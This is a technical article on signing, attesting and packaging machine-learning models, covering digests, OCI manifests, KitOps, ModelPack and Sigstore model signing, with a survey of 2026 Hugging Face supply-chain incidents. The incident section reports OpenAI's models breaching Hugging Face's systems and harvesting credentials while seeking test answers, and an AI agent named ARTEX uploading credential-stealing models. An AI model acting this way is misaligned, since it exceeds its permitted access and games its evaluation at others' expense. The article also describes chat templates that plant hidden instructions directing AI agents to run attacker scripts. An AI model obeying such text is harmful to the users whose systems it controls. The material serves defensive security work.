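# Tamper-proof packaging of machine-learning models: signing, attestation and AI software bills of materials

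## What a released model consists of and how it gets altered

Model packaging binds the files of a trained machine-learning model into one versioned bundle, so that recipients can check whether anything in it has changed. A publisher can sign the bundle, which ties it to a name, and can attach signed statements, called attestations, about how the model was made. An AI software bill of materials (AI SBOM) lists the datasets, models and software that went into the model. These methods come from software distribution, where publishers have signed their releases for decades.

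Most people who run a model downloaded it from someone else, usually through a model hub, a website where anyone with an account can publish models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub, on 26 November 2026 and searched all of them for malicious files. Many parties handle a model's files between the first training data and the machine that runs the model.

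### The parts of a release

A repository on a hub is essentially a folder. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers, often billions, that training has adjusted and that determine what the model outputs. The folder also contains a configuration file, which describes the model's architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces the model works on. Models for conversation also have a chat template. Some repositories include Python code for loading the model, and most have a model card, which is a page of documentation.

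Changing a model's weights changes its behaviour. Some file formats for weights can also hold executable code as well as data. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saves weights as pickles, Python's own format for storing objects, and a pickle can contain code that runs when a program opens it. A news report, heise online's *Hugging Face*, describes two models with malicious code of this kind that the hub's scanners did not flag. Their maker had used an unusual compression method, and one scanner apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle.

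Newer formats fix this vulnerability but sometimes have others. Safetensors files hold only numbers and a description of them, and the loader rejects any file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly. GGUF, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer, packs weights, settings and chat template into a single file. Programs that open a GGUF file read the byte ranges its header points to and ignore the rest. Düzgün explains that an attacker can therefore append an executable after the last block of weights, and the model will load and answer as before, without any warning.

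A model's configuration file contains settings, but it can also cause code to run. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, a configuration can point to Python files in the same repository, and the library is supposed to run them only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` option. In June 2026 the firm Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let a crafted configuration file run an attacker's code during a routine load even with the option off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Tarre (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, gives the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x.

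A chat template is a small program in Jinja, a language for filling in text. Before every reply, the software running the model passes the conversation through the template, and the model receives only the result. A template can therefore insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. Some runtimes render templates in a restricted engine that stops the usual attacks from reaching the operating system. The template can still steer the model, however, and a model with command-line access can then run an attacker's commands on that system.

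Altering a tokenizer's entries changes the model's behavior less noticeably, by making it receive or output the wrong words. A few tokenizers also come with their own loading code. The model card doesn't run or change the model, but it influences people deciding whether to download it.

### Digests, shared-secret codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits (64 hexadecimal characters) whether the input is a one-line configuration or 100 gigabytes of weights. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single bit gives a digest that looks unrelated. Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are more possible files than digests. But finding any such pair by brute force would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, and finding a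 second file to match a given digest would take around 2²⁵⁶.

Matching digests show, for all practical purposes, that two files are identical, but not who made them or whether they are harmless. Hashing needs no secret, so an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can also compute the new file's digest and replace the published one. The reference digest therefore has to reach the user by a route the attacker does not control.

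A shared-secret code, or message authentication code, adds a key to the calculation. Sender and receiver both hold a secret *k*. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the file *m*, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares. The usual construction, HMAC, applies the hash function *H* twice:

HMAC(*k*, *m*) = *H*(*k*₂ ‖ *H*(*k*₁ ‖ *m*))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two padded variants of the key and ‖ means joining end to end. Someone without *k* cannot produce a valid tag for an altered file. But whoever can check a tag can also make one. That is acceptable between two servers in one company. It fails for a publisher with a million downloaders, all of whom would need the key and any of whom could then pass off an altered model as genuine. Nor can a tag settle a dispute about which of the key's holders made it.

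A public-key signature is made with a private key and checked with a public one. The publisher generates both keys, keeps the private key (*sk*) secret and gives out the public key (*pk*). Signing computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)), and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*), which accepts or rejects the signature. Because the signature covers the digest *H*(*m*), its size does not grow with the model. A publisher can also cover many files at once by signing a manifest, a list of the files and their digests.

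A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. To know whose key it is, the verifier has to trust some party, key or device, which engineers call the root of trust. A thief with a stolen private key can produce valid signatures. Signatures also remain valid on old versions with known flaws and on models that their own developers trained on corrupted data.

Such packaging makes changes to a file detectable but does not prevent them. Anyone with write access to the disk can still overwrite a file, even a signed one. The packaging is therefore "tamper-evident", even where vendors sell it as "tamper-proof". To detect a change, someone must check the file against a trustworthy reference, and the machine must then load the same bytes that were checked.

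The last condition is easy to get wrong. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws that Zafran Security found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with roughly seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository's configuration for custom code in one web request and fetched the model in a second. A publisher who changed the configuration between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, could run unchecked code. The attack required a first download with nothing in the local cache, but the publisher of a popular repository could occasionally succeed by briefly switching to a malicious version and back. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in version 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026. Recording the configuration's digest at the first request and rejecting any other configuration at the second would also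 have closed this gap.

### From training data to the server

The table follows a model from its data to the machine that runs it.

| Step | Who can alter something | What they can alter | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Owners of the websites the developer copies, dataset uploaders, hired labellers | Texts, images and labels the model will learn from | Data poisoning |
| Training | The developer's staff, the cloud provider, intruders, the publisher of any base model the developer builds on | Data, training code, saved weights | Data poisoning or model tampering |
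| Conversion | Whoever converts the model to another format or shrinks it, often an unrelated volunteer | Every file, including the chat template and unused bytes | Model tampering |
| Model hub | The account's owner, the hub's staff, anyone with stolen credentials | Every file, the model card, the digests on display | Model tampering or impersonation |
| Download | Operators of mirrors, caches and networks | The bytes in transit, or which version arrives | Model tampering |
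| Server | Administrators, intruders, other software on the machine | Stored files, the template in use, weights in memory | Model tampering |

Many developers start from somebody else's released model and train it further, so the new model inherits whatever was done to the earlier one. Converting a model also interrupts the chain of checks, because the converted file has a different digest from the original and so is not covered by the first developer's signature.

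Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, which researchers have done in many experiments. Every digest and signature still checks out, because the developer releases exactly the files it meant to release. Model tampering is the unauthorised alteration of files after they have been produced, and comparing them with a digest made before the alteration exposes it. An impersonator publishes a separate model under a name similar to the genuine one's. The fake matches whatever digest the impersonator posts beside it, so the user has to check the publisher's identity. A publisher can also release harmful files under its own account name, in which case the files are authentic and the identity is correct.

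### Incidents in 2026

In four of the five cases below, attackers opened accounts on the hub and uploaded their own files. Investigators of the five cases did not report anyone altering a genuine publisher's model in place.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and came to light in May. It copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a loading script that fetched password-stealing software for Windows. By the time Hugging Face removed the repository, it was among the top trending on the site and had over 200,000 downloads. If OpenAI had signed the original, users who required that signature would have rejected the copy.

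Attackers also used loading code to spread malware through fake Qwen2 models in the autumn. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, under seven accounts, that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the campaign began in September and targeted owners of servers with graphics cards. If the user had allowed remote code, the malicious program started before any model loaded. The most popular fake, with 28,412 of the more than 32,000 downloads, contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's automated scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but missed what the Python code did. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts after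 complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Download counts exaggerate such damage. Pluto's researchers warn that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server, and they estimate the attacker's takings at about $5,000 in the main wallet, a small sum for 32,000 downloads.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, a software supply-chain company. On 24 November, an AI agent for offensive security work named ARTEX uploaded a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" model to Hugging Face. The model's loading files and two pickled weight files contained code that steals credentials, and its chat template tried to break out of its restricted engine. Fourteen seconds later, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face, which allowed JFrog to identify it. Five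 hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model, which had no weights and therefore no pickle to scan.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no real victims and could not identify the person directing the agent. Current software would have made much of the attack less effective, because PyTorch from version 2.6 blocks such pickles by default and Transformers renders templates in a sandbox. The loading files remained dangerous to anyone who had allowed remote code. Requiring the original developer's signature would have been of limited use, since other people often publish legitimate tuned versions of well-known models, which the original developer does not sign.

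Düzgün's scan was published two days later on the security site Malspark. It found five malicious repositories, all containing GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November. The headline calls these "victims", although the article notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Five in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, but the scan searched for doctored templates and hidden bytes, so this rate doesn't cover fakes like the Qwen2 ones, whose harmful part was Python code.

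An account named Mir2k had published two of the five, both "uncensored" variants of other models, with a Windows remote-access trojan appended after the weights. The uploads of 22 and 24 November had clean templates, but on 26 November the account replaced them with templates that made the models open every answer with a command that would unpack and start the trojan if the user ran it. Loading the file alone did not start the trojan. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other three models, from an account named timdedid, had a template that reacted to a common phrase in the user's message by inserting a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

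A user who had recorded the digest of a Mir2k file on 24 November and refused anything else would have avoided the armed template. The file they kept would still have contained the trojan, and a signature from Mir2k would have verified both before and after the switch. Digests also helped with the clean-up. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but on that day *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reported a model still available on Ollama, another distribution service, with 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 digest matched that of one of the malicious files, so KIberblick could identify the copy without downloading it.

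An intruder broke into the production systems of the hub itself, Hugging Face, between 9 and 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, traces the entry to a malicious dataset that exploited the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, used this access to collect cloud and cluster credentials. No model learned anything from the dataset, so this was not data poisoning. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stated that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability, while searching for the answers to the test.

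On 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages. The company's later timeline, as the security firm Elastic summarises it, lists test solutions in five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. Anyone who had recorded a model's digest before 9 July, and kept it somewhere other than the hub, could check the model independently by downloading the same version again and comparing digests.

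## Building an immutable model package

A released model consists of many files, and a digest identifies only one. Users who recorded a separate digest for every weight file, the tokenizer and the chat template would easily miss one, and would not notice if someone added a file. A model package solves this by using one digest to cover the entire release. The method comes from software containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Companies store containers on servers called registries, in a format set by an industry body, the Open Container Initiative (OCI). The format does not restrict what a bundle holds, so the same registries can store models.

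### How one digest covers every file

An OCI registry uses content addressing, which means it finds a file by its digest. A user who already has a trustworthy digest can therefore download the file from a server they don't trust.

A packing tool builds a package in four steps:

1. It hashes each part of the release. The format calls these parts layers, a word left over from containers, although a model's layers are often just single files.
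2. It writes a configuration object, a short file describing the whole package, and hashes that too. (The model's own configuration file is a different file, and is one of the layers.)
3. It writes the manifest, a text file with one entry for the configuration object and one for each layer. According to the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors*, every entry must give the item's digest, its size in bytes and its media type, a label for the kind of content.
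4. It hashes the manifest. The resulting digest names the package.

If *C* is the configuration object, *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the layers, *t* stands for a media type and |*L*| for the size of *L*, the manifest *M* and the package digest *D* are:

*M* = (*t*₀, *H*(*C*), |*C*|), (*t*₁, *H*(*L*₁), |*L*₁|), …, (*t*ₙ, *H*(*L*ₙ), |*L*ₙ|)

*D* = *H*(*M*)

Someone who knows only *D* can check everything else. They download the manifest and hash it. If the result is *D*, the manifest is the original, since nobody can feasibly construct a different one with the same digest. The digests it lists are therefore original too, and so is any layer that matches its entry. This way, a 32-byte digest protects a package of any size. The structure is called a Merkle tree or, in OCI's more general version, a Merkle graph.

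The specification recommends comparing a download's size with the size listed in the manifest before hashing it, so that a client can reject content of the wrong length early. It also recommends SHA-256 and requires every implementation to support it.

The package digest depends on the manifest's exact bytes, so even adding a space that leaves the meaning unchanged would change the digest. The specification therefore forbids registries from filling in an optional field in an already uploaded manifest, even with correct information.

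### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open chat model with 7 billion parameters to answer customer support questions and calls the result helpdesk-7b. The weights take up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the company splits them into three files. The package also contains a tokenizer, a model configuration, a chat template and the fine-tuning dataset of past support conversations. The company packs each file as its own layer in the ModelPack format, described below. The sizes of the smaller files and all the digests are invented, and the digests are shortened.

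| Part | Size | Digest of the original | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (three files) | 14 GB | `1a7e…`, `52c0…`, `9b3d…` | the same |
| Tokenizer | 9 MB | `e608…` | the same |
| Model configuration | 700 bytes | `33f1…` | the same |
| Chat template | 3 KB | `b7d2…` | `4c9a…` |
| Fine-tuning dataset | 120 MB | `6ef5…` | the same |
| Configuration object | 1 KB | `c814…` | `20ab…` |
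| Manifest, whose digest names the package | 2 KB | `a91c…` | `07be…` |

Now someone changes one byte of the chat template, turning `!=` into `==`. This reverses a condition, so the template leaves out the company's instructions to the model. The template's digest changes from `b7d2…` to `4c9a…`. The configuration object's digest changes too, because in the ModelPack format that object repeats the digests of all the layers. These two changed entries in the manifest change the package digest from `a91c…` to `07be…`. The weights keep their digests, and the registry already has them, so uploading the altered version takes about 6 KB of data.

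Whether a user notices the tampering depends on which files the attacker replaced. If the attacker overwrote only the template in the registry's storage, the template no longer matches its entry in the manifest and the download fails. If the attacker also uploaded a new manifest, every layer matches its entry. A user who asked for "the current helpdesk-7b" can then receive the altered package without a mismatch, but a user who asked for `a91c…` still cannot.

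The more finely a packer divides a model's files into layers, the more precisely the digests locate a change. A package that Docker built for the Gemma 3 model has only two layers: a licence of 8,346 bytes and a GGUF file of about 2.5 GB. Changing one byte of a chat template inside the GGUF file changes the digest of the whole file, and the publisher has to upload all of it again. The digests alone would not show whether the template or the weights had changed. Docker has since defined a layer type for storing chat templates separately. When a tool puts several files into one archive, the archive's digest likewise does not show which file changed.

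The same files can also produce different package digests, partly because archives usually record when each file was last modified. Docker avoids this within layers by storing each model file raw, without a name or date, so identical files always give identical layers. But its configuration object records the package's creation time, so repacking the same model later gives a new package digest. Matching package digests prove that two packages are identical, but if the digests differ, one has to compare the layers to find out whether the models differ.

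With reproducible packing, an outsider who rebuilds a package from the same files should get the same digest. A small packing library documented on pkg.go.dev makes its archives reproducible by sorting the entries, setting all timestamps to zero and using fixed values for file ownership.

### ModelKits and Kitfiles

KitOps is an open-source tool that packages models in this way. Ercan, chief technology officer of Jozu, the company that started the project, says organisations commonly use it to copy selected models from Hugging Face into their own registry, where they control access. KitOps now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts many open-source projects for running software on servers.

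KitOps calls its packages ModelKits. The author describes the contents in a Kitfile, a text file with sections for the model, datasets, code, prompts and documentation. For the example, it could read:

```yaml
manifestVersion: v1.0.0
package:
  name: helpdesk-7b
  version: 1.0.0
model:
  name: helpdesk-7b
  path: ./weights
  parts:
    - name: tokenizer
      path: ./tokenizer.json
    - name: model configuration
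      path: ./config.json
    - name: chat template
      path: ./chat_template.jinja
datasets:
  - name: support conversations
    path: ./data/train.jsonl
```

KitOps' *Kitfile Format for ModelKits* allows a Kitfile to name only one model but any number of datasets, code entries and prompts. Because the model is optional, a team whose AI agent uses a model hosted elsewhere can package just the agent's prompts and tool settings, which an attacker could also alter to change what the agent does. The `parts` list in the example holds files that belong with the model. According to KitOps' *Kitfile AI/ML Packaging Manifest Format Reference*, these are typically LoRA weights, small files of adjustments that a program applies on top of a model's main weights.

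The command `kit pack` reads the Kitfile and builds the ModelKit on the author's computer, with model, data, code and prompts in separate layers. `kit push` uploads it to a registry, `kit pull` downloads it, and `kit unpack` turns it back into ordinary files. KitOps' *Kit CLI Reference* explains that users can unpack selected parts. A server that only runs helpdesk-7b could use `--filter=model` and leave the training conversations in the registry, while an auditor could fetch only the dataset. Both can still check what they receive, because every layer has its own digest in the manifest.

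Selective unpacking relies on the author sorting the files correctly. The command `kit init` can write a Kitfile by guessing what each file is for, and it assigns any file it doesn't recognise to a code layer. If that happened to an unusual tokenizer file, a server that unpacked only the model would have to get the tokenizer elsewhere, and the package digest would not protect that copy.

Files that the author leaves out altogether have the same problem. In *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026) show how to package a small Qwen model with modctl, a tool that works from a similar list of files. The list includes the weights, two configuration files and Python code, but no tokenizer. They may have shortened it for the article. A company that copied it would have a correctly hashed package that cannot process text on its own.

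During `kit pull` and `kit unpack`, KitOps reads the manifest, computes the SHA-256 digest of each layer and compares it with the manifest's entry. If even one byte differs, unpacking stops with an error. KitOps describes ModelKits as "tamper-proof" on its GitHub front page and, more accurately, as "tamper-evident" in its security guide.

This check compares the layers with a manifest that usually comes from the same registry. If an attacker has replaced both, as in the second attack on helpdesk-7b above, all the layers pass. To detect the replacement, the user has to specify the expected package's digest, for example with `kit pull registry.example.com/helpdesk-7b@sha256:a91c…`, or check a signature.

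Large datasets make packages expensive to store, so since version 1.12 authors can leave a dataset in Amazon's S3 storage service and have the Kitfile point to it. KitOps' *Releases* explains that the Kitfile records the dataset's address and its ETag, an identifier that S3 assigns to each stored object. An ETag is weaker evidence than a layer digest because it is generally not a SHA-256 digest and, for files uploaded in pieces, is not a hash of the complete file. If the owner deletes the dataset from S3, the ModelKit keeps its package digest but can no longer deliver the data.

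### ModelPack and moving between formats

A registry can store a ModelKit without interpreting its contents, but a program that runs models must identify which layer holds the weights. At first, each packaging tool used its own labels for the layers. ModelPack is an attempt at a common format. The CNCF accepted it as an early-stage project in May 2025, according to *ModelPack*, a set of slides by Block, one of its maintainers. Its maintainers and contributors come from several companies, including Red Hat, Ant and Jozu, the main backer of KitOps.

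Both formats use ordinary OCI manifests and differ in what they put into them.

| | ModelKit | ModelPack |
|---|---|---|
| Media types begin with | `application/vnd.kitops.modelkit.` | `application/vnd.cncf.model.` |
| Tokenizer and model configuration | Listed as parts of the model | A separate media type |
| Prompts | A separate section of the Kitfile | No media type of their own in version 0.0.6 |
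| Configuration object | The Kitfile | General information, layer digests and technical details |
| Where a file belongs on disk | Paths in the Kitfile | An annotation on each layer |

ModelPack version 0.0.6 has media types for weights, the weights' configuration, documentation, code and datasets (pkg.go.dev, 2025). Each type has four variants, one for a raw file, one for an uncompressed archive and two for different kinds of compressed archive. A chat template has no type of its own and goes with the configuration files.

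The configuration object has three parts: `descriptor` covers the model's name, authors, version, licence and sources; `modelfs` lists the layer digests; and `config` describes the architecture, file format, number of parameters and numerical precision. In Docker's *modelpack* (2026), a code library for reading the format, every descriptive field is optional, so a valid package may contain almost no information about where the model came from. The field for training datasets, if filled in, holds web addresses without digests, and the data at those addresses can change later.

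Annotations are short notes in the manifest. The most important one in ModelPack, `org.cncf.model.filepath`, specifies a file's name and where the unpacking tool should put it. Because the name is stored in the manifest, renaming a file changes the package's digest but not the digest of the file's layer. Another annotation can record a file's owner, permissions and modification date, and changing any of these there has the same effect.

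KitOps can write ModelPack packages if the user adds `--use-model-pack` to the pack command. According to KitOps' *ModelKit Overview*, it then stores the complete Kitfile as an annotation, so other KitOps users get the full description. Packages made with other tools may have no Kitfile, but KitOps can still unpack them if their layers have the file path annotation.

Docker's software for running models can read both Docker's format and ModelPack, and CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026) reports that it can now write ModelPack too. When Docker's library converts a ModelPack configuration object to Docker's format, it keeps the common fields but drops the extended metadata. The original package still has that metadata, but someone who receives only the converted package would not know it had existed.

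Changing formats always changes the package digest, even if the model files stay the same, because the manifest has new media types and a different configuration object. If the company repacked helpdesk-7b as a ModelKit, users who had recorded `a91c…` could not tell from the new package digest that they were getting the same model, and signatures on the old package would not apply to the new one. Users could compare the layer digests instead, but only if both tools store the files in the same way, because a raw weight file and an archive containing that file have different digests.

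In mid-2025, ModelPack labels began with `application/vnd.cnai.model.`, but the project later replaced `cnai` with `cncf`. Docker's test for ModelPack labels recognises only the newer form. Changing the labels in an existing package produces a new package, so either software has to support the old labels or publishers have to repack and sign their models again.

### Attaching signatures, scans and bills of materials

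A package cannot contain a signature on its own digest, because adding the signature would change the manifest and therefore the digest. Adding a scan report would also change the digest, which is a problem because a company may scan a model again months after releasing it.

Version 1.1 of the OCI specifications solved this with a field called `subject`, described in the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024). To attach a signature or report to helpdesk-7b, a tool creates a second, small package. Its manifest lists the signature or report as a layer, and its `subject` field contains the digest `a91c…`. The tool uploads this package to the same repository, leaving the original unchanged.

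Users can then ask the registry for everything that refers to `a91c…`, and it returns a list with the digest and type of each attachment. The Open Container Initiative's *Summary of Upcoming Changes in OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1* (2023) includes an example with an attached software bill of materials. For helpdesk-7b, the list might contain a signature made with Cosign, a widely used signing tool, together with a malware scan and an AI SBOM. Some registries don't support such queries. For these, ORAS, a tool for working with OCI registries, describes a fallback in which clients look up the list under a specially named tag. Because clients maintain this list themselves, two that update it at the same time can overwrite each other's entries.

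The references run in one direction only. An attachment names the package, but the package digest doesn't depend on the attachments. This has several consequences:

- Anyone with permission to upload to the repository can attach a report, including a false one. Users have to check who signed each attachment.
- A registry, or an intruder who controls it, can leave an unfavourable scan report off the list, and `a91c…` will still match. Users can protect themselves only by requiring certain attachments and rejecting the package if one is missing.
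- Copying the package to another registry doesn't necessarily copy the attachments, because nothing in the package's manifest points to them.
- The package with the altered template, `07be…`, starts with no attachments at all. Anyone who requires the company's signature will reject it, even though 14 GB of its contents are identical to the signed version.

### Limits of immutability

Most people refer to packages by tags, readable names such as `v1` or `latest`. A tag points to a digest, and anyone with the right permissions can point it to a different one. The `kit tag` command in KitOps creates or updates a tag, and if a user gives no tag, KitOps assumes `latest`. Two servers that pull `helpdesk-7b:latest` a day apart can therefore run different packages, `a91c…` and `07be…`, and both downloads will pass the digest check. The Mir2k account used the same weakness on Hugging Face when it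 replaced harmless chat templates with malicious ones under an unchanged repository name.

Some registries can lock tags. Qi and colleagues, two of whom maintain ModelPack, list immutable tags among the features of Harbor, an open-source registry. Locking prevents accidental changes and stops attackers who can only upload. But an administrator can still unlock a tag, and users can't detect this unless they have recorded the digest. A deployment that specifies the digest instead of a tag doesn't depend on the registry's settings.

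An immutable package can still be deleted. To save space, Harbor can automatically delete versions that nobody has marked as releases. Since KitOps 1.9, removing a tag from a registry leaves the package in place, but removing a digest deletes the package and all its tags. After such a deletion, the digest `a91c…` still identifies exactly one package, but the registry no longer has it.

A package digest doesn't show who made the package. The `authors` field in a Kitfile or a ModelPack configuration object doesn't either, since whoever builds the package can write any name there. Checking the digest can reveal that the name was changed later, but not whether it was correct in the first place.

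Software can interpret the same bytes in different ways even when the digest matches. A security advisory republished by Chainguard describes such a flaw in containers. A version of the OCI format no longer required manifests to state their own type, so client programs relied on the type given in the registry's response. An attacker could craft a manifest that clients would read in two different ways, depending on that response, with the same digest. Developers fixed this in the affected software. A similar problem can arise with models if two programs load the same files under different settings.

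Packaging doesn't check whether a model is harmful. ModelPack (2025) states that the format handles model files as "opaque binaries", without inspecting their contents. A packing tool would have hashed Mir2k's GGUF file like any other, despite the trojan at the end. Qi and colleagues write that Harbor can refuse to distribute unsigned packages, "preventing model poisoning attacks". This stops attackers who try to substitute a package without having the signing key, but it doesn't stop attacks that poison the training data, because the company would sign the resulting model itself.

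### Tracing a model through its versions

A package that contains a bad model can still help people find out later what happened. If a customer complains about an answer from March, and the company logged the digest of the package it was running then, it can retrieve that exact version, test it and compare it with others. The command `kit diff` compares two ModelKits layer by layer. If the two versions of helpdesk-7b were packed as ModelKits with the chat template in its own layer, the command would show that they have the same weights and dataset but different templates. It would not show who changed the template or why.

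Shared digests also make it possible to trace a dataset to the packages that list it. If the company discovers planted conversations in dataset `6ef5…`, it can search for every package whose manifest includes that digest. The search will miss a model trained on a copy with a single corrected spelling mistake, because that copy has an unrelated digest. It will also miss any package whose author left the dataset out of the manifest.

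Finding a dataset in a package doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it. The developer could have packed the wrong file by accident, or a cleaned-up version on purpose. The package digest shows only that somebody put these weights and this dataset together. A claim about the training needs a statement from someone who observed or controlled the training.

To trace a model back further, each version's record has to list the digests of its sources. The record for helpdesk-7b would need the digest of the open model the company started from and the exact version of the training code. A ModelKit can refer to another ModelKit, so a fine-tuned model can point to its base model. But if that reference uses a tag, it may lead to a different base model a year later.

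The link between a package and the publisher's release often breaks when a company imports the model. `kit import` copies a repository from Hugging Face and packages it. Unless the user specifies a version, it takes whatever is currently on the `main` branch. The new package has a fixed digest, but `main` changes with the publisher's next update. If nobody recorded which version the command downloaded, the company can show that its copy hasn't changed since the import, but it may struggle to show which of the publisher's releases it matches. Converting the weights to another format causes a similar break.

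KitOps doesn't record who uploaded, downloaded or deleted a package. Its security guide refers users to other tools for that, including the registry and Jozu's commercial product. The Harbor registry logs these actions, but the log belongs to the registry's operator and doesn't move with the package. If a company changes registries and copies only its packages, the digests stay the same, but the company loses the record of which digest each tag pointed to and when.

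## Signing a model

A package digest identifies a model's files but not their publisher. Publishers can add their identity with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a signature format from an industry body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OMS works on an ordinary folder of files, so the publisher doesn't have to build an OCI package first. The reference tool, `model_signing`, belongs to Sigstore, an open-source project that runs free public services for signing software.

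### From a folder to a signature

Suppose the company behind helpdesk-7b wants to sign the model's seven files. The tool first hashes each file, normally with SHA-256. Version 1.1.0 added the faster hash function BLAKE3 as an option, according to the project's release notes. The tool can also split large files into portions and hash them in parallel.

Next, the tool writes the paths and digests into an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for signed claims about software. Each of its statements has a subject, which identifies the artifact by its digest, and usually a predicate, which contains the claim. In OMS, the claim is simply the list of files. For helpdesk-7b, the main part of the statement could look like this, with invented file names for the weights:

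```json
"subject": [{"name": "helpdesk-7b", "digest": {"sha256": "d40b…"}}],
"predicate": {
  "resources": [
    {"name": "chat_template.jinja",        "digest": "b7d2…"},
    {"name": "config.json",                "digest": "33f1…"},
    {"name": "data/train.jsonl",           "digest": "6ef5…"},
    {"name": "tokenizer.json",             "digest": "e608…"},
    {"name": "weights/part-1.safetensors", "digest": "1a7e…"},
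    {"name": "weights/part-2.safetensors", "digest": "52c0…"},
    {"name": "weights/part-3.safetensors", "digest": "9b3d…"}
  ]
}
```

The file digests are the same as in the ModelPack package, because that package stored each file raw. The subject's digest, `d40b…`, is new. The tool computes this root digest *R* by joining the file digests in order of file name and hashing the result:

*R* = *H*(*d*₁ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ … ‖ *d*₇)

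Sources describe this layout differently. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) puts the path and digest pairs in the subject. In Hsiang-Jen Li's walk-through, *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (2025), the verifier reads the list from the predicate and then checks a single overall digest, as in the example. The signature covers the complete list in both descriptions.

According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects "purely by digest". Other signed statements about helpdesk-7b, such as test results, can therefore still refer to `d40b…` even if someone renames the model.

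The tool then wraps the statement in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), a small format with fields for the content, the type of content and the signatures. If *m* is the statement, *t* its type and |·| the length of each, the signature is:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*("DSSEv1" ‖ |*t*| ‖ *t* ‖ |*m*| ‖ *m*))

with spaces between the parts. Because the signature covers the type, an attacker cannot pass the statement to another program as a different kind of document. The envelope also stores the exact bytes of the statement, so the verifier doesn't have to reproduce its spacing.

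Finally, the tool saves the envelope and the material for checking the signature in a file called a Sigstore bundle. Depending on how the publisher signs, this material identifies a public key or contains certificates, sometimes with a log entry. The bundle, named `model.sig` by default, is a detached signature, a separate file that leaves the model's own files unchanged. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that storing signatures inside the model would mean adapting an ever-growing number of model formats.

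### Verification and what makes it fail

To verify a model, the user gives the tool the folder, the bundle and the signer identity they expect. The tool checks the signature on the statement, hashes the files on disk again and compares the new hashes with the signed list. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation says that signing has default settings but verification does not, so users have to specify whose signature they accept.

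| What happens to helpdesk-7b | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| An attacker changes one byte of the chat template | Fails: the template's digest is `4c9a…`, not `b7d2…` |
| An attacker also writes `4c9a…` into the signed list | Fails: the signature doesn't match the new list |
| An attacker signs the altered folder under another identity | Fails if the user asked for the company's identity |
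| A file goes missing | Fails |
| Someone adds a Python file | Fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Someone edits a file that the company excluded from signing | Passes |
| The company signs a model it trained on poisoned data | Passes |

Two published tests confirm some of these results. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting its configuration file, after which the tool reported a signature mismatch. Li found that verification failed when he removed one character from a certificate in the bundle, and also when he named Google as the login provider for a signature he had made through GitHub.

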